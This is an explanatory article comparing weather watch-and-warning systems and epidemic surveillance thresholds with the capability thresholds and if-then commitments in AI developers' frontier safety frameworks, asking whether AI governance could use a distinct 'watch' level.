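# Watch and warning levels for emerging AI capabilities

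## Alert levels in other fields and capability thresholds in AI

An alert level is a named step on a scale that an authority uses to tell people how near or serious a danger is and what to do about it. Weather services use alert levels for storms and floods, and public health agencies use them for epidemics. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published their own scales. These describe abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the protections the company would then need. The two kinds of scale share some vocabulary, and some AI companies run what they call "early warning" tests, but an AI threshold has a different purpose from a storm watch, which tells the public that a storm is possible.

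### Monitoring, watches and warnings

Suppose a slow, wet storm may cross a river town's valley at the end of the week. On Monday no alert is in force. At this stage, called monitoring, gauges record the rainfall and the height of the river, forecasters run their models, and the townspeople don't need to do anything.

By Wednesday the forecasters think heavy rain is much more likely, but they cannot yet tell which valley will get it, so the weather service issues a watch. A watch means that the risk of a hazardous event has increased significantly but its occurrence, location or timing is still uncertain, according to the US National Weather Service's *Watch, Warning, and Advisory Definitions*. People prepare but do not leave home yet. A shopkeeper moves stock upstairs, and the council tests its pumps. Everyone else can check the forecast often, as *Your guide to advisories, watches and warnings*,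 from the weather service's parent agency, NOAA, advises for winter storms.

On Friday, heavy rain is falling upstream and the river is rising. The service now issues a warning, which means that a hazardous event is occurring or very likely to occur. A warning calls for immediate action, so people in the low streets leave and the police close the bridge. Binghamton University's campus guide, *National Weather Service (NWS) Alerts*, also says that anyone in the path of a storm should take protective action.

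The *alarm level* entry in the American Meteorological Society's glossary of meteorology gives the example of a flood warning that goes out before the river reaches flood stage, because a warning needs some lead time. Lead time is the time between an alert and the arrival of the hazard. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a reference work for weather and flood specialists, describes it as the period that allows people to prepare. In the river town, the watch gave about two days of lead time and the warning a few hours. But the earlier alert carried a greater risk of being a false alarm, an alert for an event that does not occur. On Wednesday the storm might still have missed the valley, and the shopkeeper would then have carried the stock upstairs for nothing.

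A trigger is the stated reading or finding that moves an alert from one level to another. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Trigger mechanism* entry, the criterion must be set in advance, and meeting it must start an action. River gauges are the simplest example, because anyone can read them and nobody has to argue about the threshold while the water is rising. The National Weather Service's glossary defines an "action stage" as the height of a rising stream at which the service or one of its partners needs to take some step to prepare for possible flooding, usually one specified in the local forecast office's manual. Some offices also set an "alert stage", at which officials such as the county sheriff learn of the threat.

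Other triggers leave more to judgement. A tornado watch, for example, depends on how forecasters interpret the atmosphere. The State of Maine's *Watch, Warning and Advisory Criteria* describes watches in general only as a sign that conditions favour severe weather.

### Certainty levels and severity levels

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. An alert scale can track either. A certainty level indicates how likely and how near a hazard is, while a severity level indicates how bad the hazard is, or would be if it occurred.

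American weather alerts differ in both certainty and severity, which makes them easy to misread. When a flood watch becomes a flood warning, forecasters have become more certain that the flood will happen. The National Weather Service also issues advisories, which, like warnings, are defined as applying when an event is occurring or has a very high probability of occurring. But a warning concerns a threat to life or property, while an advisory concerns a significant inconvenience. Someone who read advisory, watch and warning as three steps on a single scale might conclude that a watch for a deadly flood is only a little more serious than an advisory for slippery roads.

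A technical standard for emergency messages pulls the ingredients fully apart. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a format that lets one message set off sirens, phone alerts and broadcasts together, requires separate entries for severity, certainty and urgency whenever a message describes an event:

- Severity runs from "minor" to "extreme", according to the threat to life or property.
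- Certainty runs from "unlikely" through "possible" (a probability of about 50% or less) and "likely" (above about 50%) to "observed".
- Urgency records how soon people should respond: immediately, within the next hour, or in the near future.

A dam that might fail next week would rate as extreme, possible and in the near future. Drizzle that has already begun would rate as minor and observed. A watch and a warning differ in how likely the event is and how soon it is expected, so the term "certainty level" covers both.

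### Frontier models and capability thresholds

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a written question, and produces an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Developers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. "Frontier AI" is a loose term for the most capable models of the moment that can handle a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model of one year may be unremarkable the next. Bengio and colleagues note that some capabilities emerge unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training setup. Developers therefore have to test a model to find out what it can do.

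Such a test is a capability evaluation. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on AI safety policy, first describes the evaluation that would show conclusively whether a model helps novices make and release biological or chemical weapons. Experimenters would give people with no relevant expertise basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody could run this experiment, so testers use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe or, most commonly when the primer appeared, questions about chemistry and biology.

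A river gauge measures the height of the river itself, whereas most AI evaluations test a model on a substitute for the dangerous task, such as a set of questions. Because the substitute is usually easier than the real task, a model that does badly on it probably could not guide anyone through the real task, while a model that does well may or may not be able to.

A capability threshold is an AI ability that a developer says requires stronger safeguards. These may be filters that block dangerous answers, or tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. Regulators have also used the amount of computation in training, which is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic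 risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

Developers set out their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and that eleven other companies have followed. Companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but Williams and Freund note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. Bengio and colleagues find that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can act autonomously.

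The tiers in these frameworks are mostly severity levels. OpenAI's framework has two, "High" and "Critical". In the summary by Bengio and colleagues, a model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model already has the ability in question, or its developer treats it as if it did, so the two tiers don't correspond to a storm watch and a storm warning. The High label also doesn't indicate how soon a Critical model might arrive.

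### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment links a threshold to its safeguards: if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that if the safeguard is not ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or stops developing it, until it is.

In the primer's example, X, which it calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively so that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Notes add that the person might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. Under Y, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.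 A developer that can do neither should not even keep such a model.

Part of the appeal is that people can agree on the commitment without agreeing on a forecast. People who expect the capability within a year can sign because they also expect the safeguards by then, while those who think it will never come can sign because they expect to do little more than some testing. The primer acknowledges that testers can probably never entirely rule out that a model has the capability, that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold against large commercial opportunities, and that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A later change to Anthropic's RSP supports the point about commercial pressure. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause, arguing, as Williams and Freund report, that some of its promises made sense only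 if competitors matched them.

Most AI thresholds in if-then commitments specify what must be true once a capability exists. They lack an equivalent of a storm watch, which would specify what to do while the capability may exist soon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores company policies, criticizes a rule under which the developer halts only after a model has passed the critical threshold, because a model could be critically dangerous during development before anyone had detected it. The review calls for a credible plan to pause before the capability appears.

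Developers have partial answers. Many frameworks include a buffer, a gap between the test result that sets off the safeguards and the threshold, so that the safeguards begin when the capability seems near. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards because a new model had set off an early-warning alert, or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. This caution is sensible, but it moves the warning line earlier without adding a new level. The response is still the full set of safeguards, and it still concerns a model the company has already built. A watch would be a separate level with a lighter response, and it could cover models that nobody has trained yet.

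OpenAI came closer to that in an early version of its framework. In a passage that the Carnegie Endowment quotes, the company committed to hardening its security if it reached, or forecast that it would reach, "high" risk in any category. Sixteen companies also pledged in 2024 to monitor how close their models were to a threshold, but the pledge does not specify what they would do if a model got close. The central question is therefore whether AI developers and governments could have a real watch level, with its own trigger and duties, and whether the experience of weather services and epidemic surveillance would help them design one.

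### The five parts of an alert system

The name of an alert level matters less than the warning system it belongs to. *Early warning system* (United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, 2017) lists four elements of an effective system: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of warnings by an official source, and preparedness to respond. It adds that a failure in one element could cause the whole system to fail. For example, even a perfect flood forecast doesn't help a town that never receives it or has no pumps.

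A slightly different division into five parts is more useful for comparing storms and epidemics with AI models, because it treats the trigger and the end of an alert as separate parts.

1. Measurement: who observes what, and how closely the observation tracks the danger.
2. Trigger: which reading or finding changes the level, and whether anyone fixed it beforehand.
3. Announcement: who declares the new level, and to whom.
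4. Response: who must then do something, and what.
5. Lowering the level: what evidence or lapse of time brings the alert down, and who decides.

Discussions of AI thresholds tend to focus on measurement, trigger and response. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, describes a functioning commitment as a trigger condition specified in advance, an evaluation result that clearly crosses it, and documented consequences. Emergency services have had to be just as exact about who issues an alert and how it ends. Every message in the OASIS format must identify its sender, and the format provides for an expiry time, a cancellation that refers back to the original alert, and an "all clear" once the event no longer poses a threat.

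## How weather services separate outlooks, watches and warnings

On a tornado day in the United States, all five parts of an alert system operate within a few hours. The Storm Prediction Center, a national office of the National Weather Service in Norman, Oklahoma, looks for places where dangerous thunderstorms may form and issues the early alerts. Once a particular storm becomes dangerous, one of the service's 122 local forecast offices issues the warning.

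### One tornado day, from outlook to emergency

The table shows the five steps for an example spring day when storms form over western Oklahoma in mid-afternoon and reach the suburbs of Oklahoma City by evening. It includes the National Weather Service's usual durations for watches and warnings.

| Step | Issuer | Area | Duration | Evidence | Expected public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convective outlook | Storm Prediction Center | National map with risk areas | One day per map, up to eight days ahead | Computer models and observations | Know the risk and check again |
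| Mesoscale discussion | Storm Prediction Center | Part of a state, or a few states | A few hours | Latest satellite, radar and ground readings | None; it is mainly for professionals |
| Tornado watch | Storm Prediction Center, with local offices | Many counties, often about 25,000 square miles | 4 to 8 hours | Forecast of organized thunderstorms | Review safety rules and be ready to move |
| Tornado warning | Local forecast office | The path of one storm | About 30 minutes | Radar indication or a reliable spotter report | Take shelter immediately |
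| Tornado emergency | Local forecast office, within a warning | A populated place in the tornado's path | As for the warning | Confirmed tornado that could do catastrophic damage | Take the best shelter available at once |

The first sign of possible severe storms can come a week ahead, in the convective outlook ("convective" refers to the rising warm air that drives thunderstorms). For days four to eight, forecasters use only two probabilities, 15% and 30%. If no area reaches 15%, they use one of two phrases, which the Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks* defines. "Potential too low" means that severe storms at that probability appear highly unlikely. "Predictability too low" means that such storms may be possible but the forecasts disagree too much about where or whether they will occur. Without the second phrase, people could take an empty map to mean that severe storms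 are unlikely when forecasters don't know.

For the next three days, the outlook gives finer probabilities of severe weather within 25 miles of a given point. A 15% chance of a tornado is serious, because the normal daily probability peaks at slightly above 2% even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country. The outlook also sorts the risk into five categories, from "marginal" to "high". Some part of the country reaches at least marginal on about 270 to 280 days a year, and high on only two or three. Suppose the morning outlook gives central Oklahoma a 15% tornado probability, which puts it in the middle category, "enhanced". The center issues the outlook for the current day five times, starting at 1 a.m. Oklahoma time in spring, and the category may change with each issue.

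Early in the afternoon, conditions over western Oklahoma begin to match the forecast. The center publishes a mesoscale discussion, a short technical text with a map, usually half an hour to several hours before a watch. ("Mesoscale" weather is larger than one storm but smaller than a continental weather system.) The forecasters describe the conditions and estimate the probability that they will issue a watch. The public doesn't have to do anything, but a local office can bring in extra staff.

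At about 3 p.m. the center decides on a tornado watch. According to the National Weather Service, it issues one when forecasters expect organized thunderstorms to produce three or more tornadoes, or any tornado that could do EF2 or greater damage. The EF (Enhanced Fujita) scale rates tornadoes from 0 to 5 by the damage they do, and an EF2 can tear the roof off a well-built house. The center issues a severe thunderstorm watch when forecasters expect six or more occurrences of hail at least one inch across, or damaging winds of at least 58 miles per hour.

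These figures standardize what forecasters must believe before they issue a watch, but they are not physical measurements like a river gauge reading. They also set a minimum severity, so one weak tornado would not meet the criterion, however likely it was. Even a watch, which is mainly a certainty level, therefore requires a decision about how bad an event must be to matter.

Before issuing the watch, the center usually discusses it with the local offices concerned. It then sends out a preliminary version, and the local offices add or remove counties. This gives the people who know the area a say without making each one forecast the whole storm system. Once the watch is issued, residents review their safety rules and make sure they can reach shelter.

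By 6 p.m. one storm is rotating. A forecaster at the local office issues a tornado warning, which requires a radar indication of a tornado or a reliable spotter report. The forecaster gives the storm's location and names the towns in its path, where people should take shelter at once. A severe thunderstorm warning requires the same kinds of evidence for one-inch hail or 58-mile-per-hour winds. It usually lasts an hour.

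A tornado watch is based on a forecast for a region, whereas a tornado warning is based on something that radar or a person has detected in one storm. Radar usually shows rotation inside the storm rather than a tornado on the ground, and many warned storms never produce a tornado. If a tornado appears where nobody expected one, the local office can issue a warning without a prior watch.

Local offices follow a tornado warning with severe weather statements, which they use to update the tornado's position and later to announce the end of the warning. The offices also announce when a watch expires or forecasters cancel it.

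If spotters confirm a large tornado heading for a suburb, the office can declare a tornado emergency, the strongest wording available inside a tornado warning. Forecasters in Norman improvised the phrase on 3 May 1999, as a violent tornado approached the Oklahoma City area, and the service later adopted it. The emergency mainly adds a higher level of severity, since the ordinary warning already told people to shelter immediately and the tornado may already have been certain.

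### How tornado watches began

On 20 March 1948, a tornado struck Tinker Air Force Base, near Oklahoma City, and surprised the base's forecasters. Two Air Force officers, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, then studied the weather patterns that had preceded earlier tornadoes. Five days later they saw a similar pattern and forecast a tornado. Crews secured what they could, and that evening a second tornado hit the base. The pattern gave the officers a good reason to expect tornadoes in the region, but they could not have known from it that one would hit the base again, so they were right about the location by luck.

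Civilian forecasters at the time were reluctant to try. The Weather Bureau, as the National Weather Service was then called, had for decades discouraged its staff from using the word "tornado" in forecasts because it feared causing panic. It relaxed that policy in 1950, and in March 1952 it issued its first public tornado bulletins, the forerunners of today's watches.

### Lead times for hurricanes

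Hurricanes move slowly enough for forecasters to set the lead time in advance. The National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane watch when hurricane conditions, meaning sustained winds of at least 74 miles per hour, are possible in an area, and a warning when it expects them. It aims to issue a watch 48 hours, and a warning 36 hours, before tropical-storm-force winds, which start at 39 miles per hour, are expected to arrive. It uses these weaker winds for timing because boarding up windows or driving away becomes dangerous well before hurricane-force winds arrive.

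Forecasters therefore base a hurricane warning on a forecast, because evacuating a coast can take more than a day. They can wait for detection before issuing a tornado warning, because reaching a basement takes a minute or two. The longer people need to protect themselves, the less certainty forecasters can wait for. An AI developer that needed six months to secure its model weights would likewise have to act on a forecast. If it waited for a test to show that the model was already dangerous, the weights would not be secure for another six months.

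### The trouble with "advisory"

Statom (2026) reported in *November 26, 2026* that on Thanksgiving night, most of Middle Tennessee was under a winter weather advisory and the Plateau was under a winter storm warning. The two alerts differed only in severity, though a newcomer might have thought the storm was definite on the Plateau and still uncertain around Nashville.

NOAA's *Improving National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration Communication of Hazardous Weather and Water*, a report to the US Congress covering 2017 to 2019, gives several reasons for the confusion. "Watch" and "warning" begin with the same two letters. "Advisory" has no particular connection with certainty or severity, and people often mistake the three terms for levels on a single scale. Forecasters also had to choose from more than 100 alert products, such as "coastal flood advisory" and "excessive heat warning".

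The National Weather Service had begun to study the problem through a programme called Hazard Simplification. Between May and July 2014, social scientists from the service, its parent agency and a contractor held 20 focus groups in four parts of the country. Eastern Research Group's *National Weather Service Hazard Simplification Project Social Science Research for Phase I* (2014) lists the participants as 98 members of the public, 58 staff of local forecast offices, 40 emergency managers and 28 broadcast meteorologists and other media professionals. Participants had the most trouble with the term "advisory". Many members of the public, and some emergency managers, didn't know what it meant and thought an advisory was less of a concern than a watch.

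The researchers acknowledged that focus groups can suggest a problem but can't show how common it is, so the contractor ran seven surveys in February and March 2018. The surveys covered six hazards, with separate winter surveys for mild and cold regions. Eastern Research Group's *National Weather Service Hazard Simplification* (2018) reports 7,492 responses in all. Each survey tested three terms with three-option multiple-choice questions, so random guesses would be right about 33% of the time.

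| Survey | Watch correct | Advisory correct | Warning correct | Emergency correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter weather, mild regions | 70.6% | 14.5% | 43.1% | – |
| Winter weather, cold regions | 68.9% | 17.4% | 43.8% | – |
| Thunderstorms | 43.5% | 24.3% | 56.8% | – |
| Tornadoes | 67.3% | – | 70.6% | 28.9% |
| Coastal flooding | 41.6% | 44.4% | 55.6% | – |
| Flash flooding | 50.0% | – | 64.5% | 62.2% |
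| Areal flooding (over a wide area) | 44.4% | 42.6% | 43.6% | – |

The winter advisory results are the most informative. If people hadn't known the term, about a third should have picked the right definition by chance. Only about one in six or seven did, so most respondents must have misunderstood it. Results for different hazards aren't strictly comparable, because respondents in the two winter surveys chose a definition for a given term, while those in the other five chose a term for a given definition. NOAA also extends the results to the whole US population, which seems a little generous given that the samples in five of the surveys could be up to 65% women. But neither limitation comes close to explaining a score of 14.5%.

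In a companion study, *Hazard Simplification Project*, Williams (2018) asked people about excessive heat and high winds. For heat, their sense of risk and urgency rose from watch to advisory to warning, as it should. But those who saw a "wind advisory" perceived less risk, less urgency and even a lower probability than those who saw a "high wind watch". People apparently took the advisory to mean that the wind was less likely, when it meant that the wind would be less severe.

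Many people misunderstand even the familiar terms. Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication for insurers, reports a survey in parts of Tennessee, Missouri, Arkansas and Mississippi in which nearly half of respondents could not accurately define a tornado warning. Only 11% knew that it means somebody has sighted a tornado or radar has indicated one, while another 35% gave just one of those conditions. Many mistook a warning for a watch. Respondents did better in the 2018 tornado survey, perhaps because choosing a term from three options is easier than supplying the criteria.

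### Why advisories are still in use

The 2018 surveys also tested four sets of replacement terms against the current ones. One set replaced "watch" with "notice" and "advisory" with "alert". Another began with "possible conditions" and moved through orange, red and purple warning levels. Respondents followed a storm through four messages. The messages began with a baseline description and a watch-level alert, then raised or lowered the alert. After each message, respondents chose whether to do nothing, monitor the forecast, prepare, take some action or take full protective action.

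NOAA reports that parts of these two sets did better than the current system at getting people to monitor, prepare and act, by statistically significant margins. Williams was less enthusiastic about the results for heat and wind, where the colour set beat the current terms in 25% of comparisons and did worse in 10%, which Williams called "not a staggering result". At the watch level for wind, the existing "high wind watch" did better than every alternative. The evidence against the word "advisory" was therefore much stronger than the evidence against "watch".

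The National Weather Service settled on a smaller reform. Its *Should Advisories Go Away?* proposes keeping only watches and warnings and using plain-language statements for everything less serious. Its *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* gives an example that people can understand without learning a special term: "SNOW: Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM".

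In March 2021 the National Weather Service announced that it would discontinue its advisory headlines no earlier than 2024. Some would become warnings, because *Public Information Statement 21-12* (2021) judged the conditions behind tsunami and small craft advisories to be life-threatening. A later Q&A from the service, *Hazard Simplification Project*, moved the earliest date to 2025 and promised at least six months' notice. In February 2024 the service was still finalizing how the replacement would work, according to Nagele (2024), in *Making Alerts Actionable and Understandable*. When it renamed its wind chill alerts that October, it kept the advisory as a cold weather advisory, according to WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024).

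The removal has still not taken effect. In *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026), issued on 1 September, the National Weather Service treats advisories as a current product and asks for comments on a new format for distributing them. Huntsman (2026) reported in *Winter Weather Advisory Continues Until Tomorrow* that a winter weather advisory was in force in many parts of Utah on 4 December.

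Changing the terms is difficult partly because other organizations have built them into their own rules. In 2016 the service surveyed more than 4,500 people and organizations in 32 sectors, including schools, utilities and insurers. More than 80% of the organizations said they could adjust to a new system with at least a year's notice, so their resistance alone doesn't explain the delay. NOAA also expected that a major change could involve international treaties, phone alerts, forecasters' software and staff training. AI companies and governments could still avoid this problem, because few laws or contracts yet depend on the names of AI alert levels. Before adopting any names, they could test them on the people who would have to respond to the alerts.

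### Putting severity inside the alert

The National Weather Service also conveys severity through impact-based warnings, which describe what a storm is likely to do to people and property. It first tried them in 2012, a year after a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri. The warnings have separate lines for the hazard, the source of the information and the impact, so readers learn both how bad the threat is and how forecasters know about it. *NWS Hazard Simplification (Haz Simp) Project Update* (2023) gives a flash flood example in which the hazard is heavy rain producing flooding, the source is county officials and radar, and the impact is flooding on the main street of Ellicott City, Maryland.

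Forecasters can add a damage tag to some of these warnings. For tornadoes, the tags are "considerable" and, in a tornado emergency, "catastrophic". For severe thunderstorms, a "destructive" tag requires winds of at least 80 miles per hour or hail at least 2.75 inches across. Since 2021, thunderstorm warnings have set off an emergency alert on mobile phones in the area only if they carry that tag. A more severe storm can therefore reach more people without changing what "warning" means. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-52* (2026), the service planned to let forecasters add the words "Particularly Dangerous Situation" to warnings for blizzards and ice storms from about 1 October 2026.

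Outlooks also changed in March 2026, when the Storm Prediction Center introduced three levels of conditional intensity, which indicate how violent severe storms would be if they occurred. Before then, forecasters could mark an area for especially severe weather only if the probability of it was at least 10%. The center called this the "coverage trap", because a few very violent storms could be possible over an area where the probability was too low for the mark. The mark also did not distinguish an EF2 tornado from an EF5, the most destructive kind. Forecasters practised with the new levels internally for more than four years before the center introduced them. The National Weather Service (2026) quoted one of the center's meteorologists as saying that forecasters could now convey a threat when "the probability of a severe hazard is low but the intensity is high".

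The two numbers still combine into the five categories. In the Storm Prediction Center's conversion table, a 5% tornado probability is normally a "slight" risk but becomes "enhanced" at the second intensity level. A 60% probability with no intensity level is also "enhanced". The single category lets an emergency manager compare days quickly, but someone who sees only the category cannot tell whether to expect many ordinary tornadoes or a small chance of violent ones.

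### The UK's likelihood and impact matrix

The Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather service, has no separate watch. Its warnings are yellow, amber or red, and they combine likelihood and impact from the start. Forecasters choose the colour using a grid with four levels of each, from very low to high. Impact means the effect on people, such as blocked roads, power cuts or danger to life, so the same depth of snow can lead to a different colour in a city at rush hour than on an empty moor.

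Suppose that on a Monday most computer forecasts show Thursday's snowstorm moving out to sea, but a few show it coming ashore, where it would cut off villages and bring down power lines. The cell of the grid for very low likelihood and high impact is yellow, so the Met Office can issue a yellow warning even though the storm will probably miss. If later forecasts consistently show the storm coming ashore, the likelihood rises to high while the impact stays high. That is the grid's only red cell, so the warning becomes red. A US forecaster with Monday's forecasts might mention the storm in an outlook but would have to decide whether the risk had risen enough for a watch.

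A yellow warning therefore sometimes serves as a watch, but it also covers likely, low-impact weather, such as snow that is very likely to make a few roads slippery. A driver who hears only "yellow" doesn't know whether to allow ten extra minutes or to think about cancelling a trip. To address this, the Met Office publishes the grid with each warning and marks the relevant cell, so anyone who looks can see both the likelihood and the impact.

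An AI alert scale could have the same ambiguity. A single amber level might cover both a model that can probably help with minor cyberattacks and one that has a small chance of enabling a biological attack. The first could require better filters and the second rapid further testing. The public could still see a single colour, but responders would need the likelihood and severity separately, as they do for snow.

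## How epidemic surveillance moves from alert to emergency

Epidemiologists often learn of an outbreak only after people have fallen ill, whereas weather forecasters can usually see the conditions for a storm before it forms. Most epidemic alerts therefore start from a count of patients or a report of unusual deaths, and someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. A health officer may make that decision for a district and a ministry for a country. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, makes it for the world.

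### Case counts and rumours

Health agencies use two kinds of surveillance. In indicator-based surveillance, they count things they have defined in advance, such as measles cases or hospital admissions for pneumonia. In event-based surveillance, they look for anything unusual in less orderly sources, such as news stories and social media. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and challenges in infectious disease surveillance and early warning*, note that indicators track known diseases well but can miss a new one. Event-based surveillance can pick up a new threat quickly but can also raise false alarms, because many of its sources are unreliable.

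The counts are slower than rumours because a patient has to fall ill and see a doctor, who then has to file a report. Yang, Shan and colleagues, in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, give ProMED-mail and HealthMap, which gather outbreak reports from around the world, as examples of event-based platforms. They also cite research in which language models detected an epidemic from Twitter posts about symptoms about 7.6 days before the official data did.

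At first, a report from either stream is only a signal. Staff discard duplicates and obvious errors, then check the rest with a source such as the hospital named in a news story. They ask whether the patients exist, what they have in common and whether a laboratory has tested any samples. If these checks support the signal, staff assess how far the disease might spread and how much harm it might do, then decide whether to issue an alert. WHO can also ask a government about an unofficial report. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding set of rules on health risks that cross borders, the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

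In May 2026, health workers in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, reported unusual clusters of deaths. At least four of the dead were health workers whose symptoms suggested a viral haemorrhagic fever. A laboratory found Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, in eight of the first 13 samples, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The Congolese health ministry declared an outbreak on 15 May, and WHO reports that Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day.

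Checking continued after the alert. WHO's first statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but a second test came back negative and WHO corrected the text. Verification can take much longer where laboratories are scarce. Shen and colleagues describe an illness that struck the same country in October 2024. Investigators took until December to identify the cause, a respiratory infection complicated by malaria.

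Most AI evaluations resemble indicator-based surveillance, because developers test for dangers they have already thought of. If a model had a dangerous ability that nobody had written a test for, the first sign might be an odd report from a user or an outside researcher. Somebody would need to collect and check such reports.

### A statistical trigger, step by step

Daily counts go up and down by chance, so health departments need a rule for deciding which rises deserve attention. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included a simple one in its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS). It designed this software to catch the first signs of a bioterrorist attack, but health departments have also used it for ordinary outbreaks. In the rule's most basic version, the software calculates the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the previous seven days' counts. It flags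 today's count if it is more than three standard deviations above that mean.

Suppose a city's hospitals record 9, 12, 10, 7, 13, 10 and 9 emergency visits for severe diarrhoea over seven days. The mean is 10. The differences from the mean are −1, 2, 0, −3, 3, 0 and −1, and their squares add up to 24. Dividing by six, one less than the number of days, gives 4, whose square root, 2, is the standard deviation. The threshold for day 8 is 10 + (3 × 2) = 16, and the software will flag a count of 17 or more.

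Now suppose that an outbreak begins slowly, with 15 visits on day 8, 18 on day 9 and 21 on day 10.

| Day | Visits | Mean of previous seven days | Standard deviation | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | No |
| 9 | 18 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 18.9 | No |
| 10 | 21 | 11.7 | 3.8 | 23.2 | No |

The rule does not flag the doubling in visits because each day's extra patients become part of the next day's baseline. A second version of EARS leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the current day. On day 10 its baseline is still days 1 to 7, so the threshold is 16 and the 21 visits trigger a flag. A third version combines the excess over three days, so several fairly high counts in a row can trigger a flag.

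If there were no outbreak and the counts followed a bell curve, the basic version of the rule would flag about one day in 65, partly because seven days are too few to measure normal variation well. A department that applied it to 65 combinations of hospital and symptom could expect about one false flag a day. The first response to a flag therefore has to take little effort. An epidemiologist looks for data-entry errors, reads the records behind the count and perhaps phones the hospital.

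Developers who compared each new AI model only with the last few could make the same mistake as the basic version of EARS. If scores rose steadily, no single model would look abnormal, even after a very large total rise. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but only if someone knows where to set it.

### When the disease comes back every winter

EARS works poorly for influenza, which rises every winter in temperate countries. Health agencies expect an epidemic each year, so they want to know when it has started and whether it is worse than usual. Many European countries answer both questions with the moving epidemic method, developed by Spanish researchers, which uses weekly illness rates from past seasons, usually five to ten.

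The software first divides each past season into weeks before, during and after the epidemic by finding the shortest run of weeks that contains most of the season's cases. It stops lengthening the run when another week would add few cases. It then calculates the mean of the highest weekly rates from before the past epidemics, about 30 values in all. The epidemic threshold is the upper confidence limit of that mean, which is somewhat higher than the mean to allow for uncertainty. If this winter's rate goes above the threshold, the agency announces that the flu season has begun. The software also uses the weeks after past epidemics to calculate a threshold for the end of the season.

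The highest rates during past epidemics set further thresholds for medium, high and very high intensity. The agency can therefore use one weekly rate to determine both a certainty level (the epidemic has arrived) and a severity level (it is worse than most). But the method only works for a disease with several comparable seasons on record. Nobody could have used it for COVID-19 in early 2020, and a new type of AI model would present the same problem.

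### Two thresholds for meningitis

The clearest public health example of a watch followed by a warning comes from the African meningitis belt, which runs from Senegal to Ethiopia. Bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, spreads there in the dry season, and a district can go from a few cases to an epidemic within weeks. WHO's 2014 guidance sets two thresholds for the weekly number of suspected cases in a district, with different actions for each.

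| | Alert threshold | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| District of 30,000 to 100,000 people | 3 suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week, with a minimum of 2 cases | 10 suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week |
| District of fewer than 30,000 people | 2 suspected cases in a week, or more cases than in past non-epidemic years | 5 suspected cases in a week, or weekly cases that keep doubling over three weeks |
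| Action | Inform the authorities, investigate, send samples to a laboratory, strengthen surveillance and prepare to respond | Vaccinate the population if the vaccine matches the strain, distribute antibiotics, follow the epidemic treatment plan and inform the public |

In a district of 80,000 people, the alert rate is equivalent to 2.4 cases a week, so the third suspected case in a week puts the district on alert. Health workers then send patients' spinal fluid to a laboratory to identify the type of bacterium, because a vaccine against one type may not protect against another. If the weekly count reaches eight, the district has crossed the epidemic threshold. WHO advises vaccinating within four weeks of crossing it, since a later campaign may start after the epidemic has peaked. The samples taken during the alert may already have shown which vaccine to order, which saves time.

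Small districts need a separate rule because even a few cases there produce a high rate. In a district of 10,000 people, one case is a rate of 10 per 100,000, which would count as an epidemic. The separate rule requires five cases in a week, or a rise such as one case, then two, then four.

WHO lowered its meningitis thresholds in 2014. Previously the alert rate was 5 per 100,000 and the epidemic rate was 15, or 10 in places at especially high risk. By then, a new vaccine had nearly eliminated the type of meningitis that had caused the largest epidemics. The remaining types tended to cause smaller outbreaks, so a district that waited for a rate of 15 might have vaccinated too late or never.

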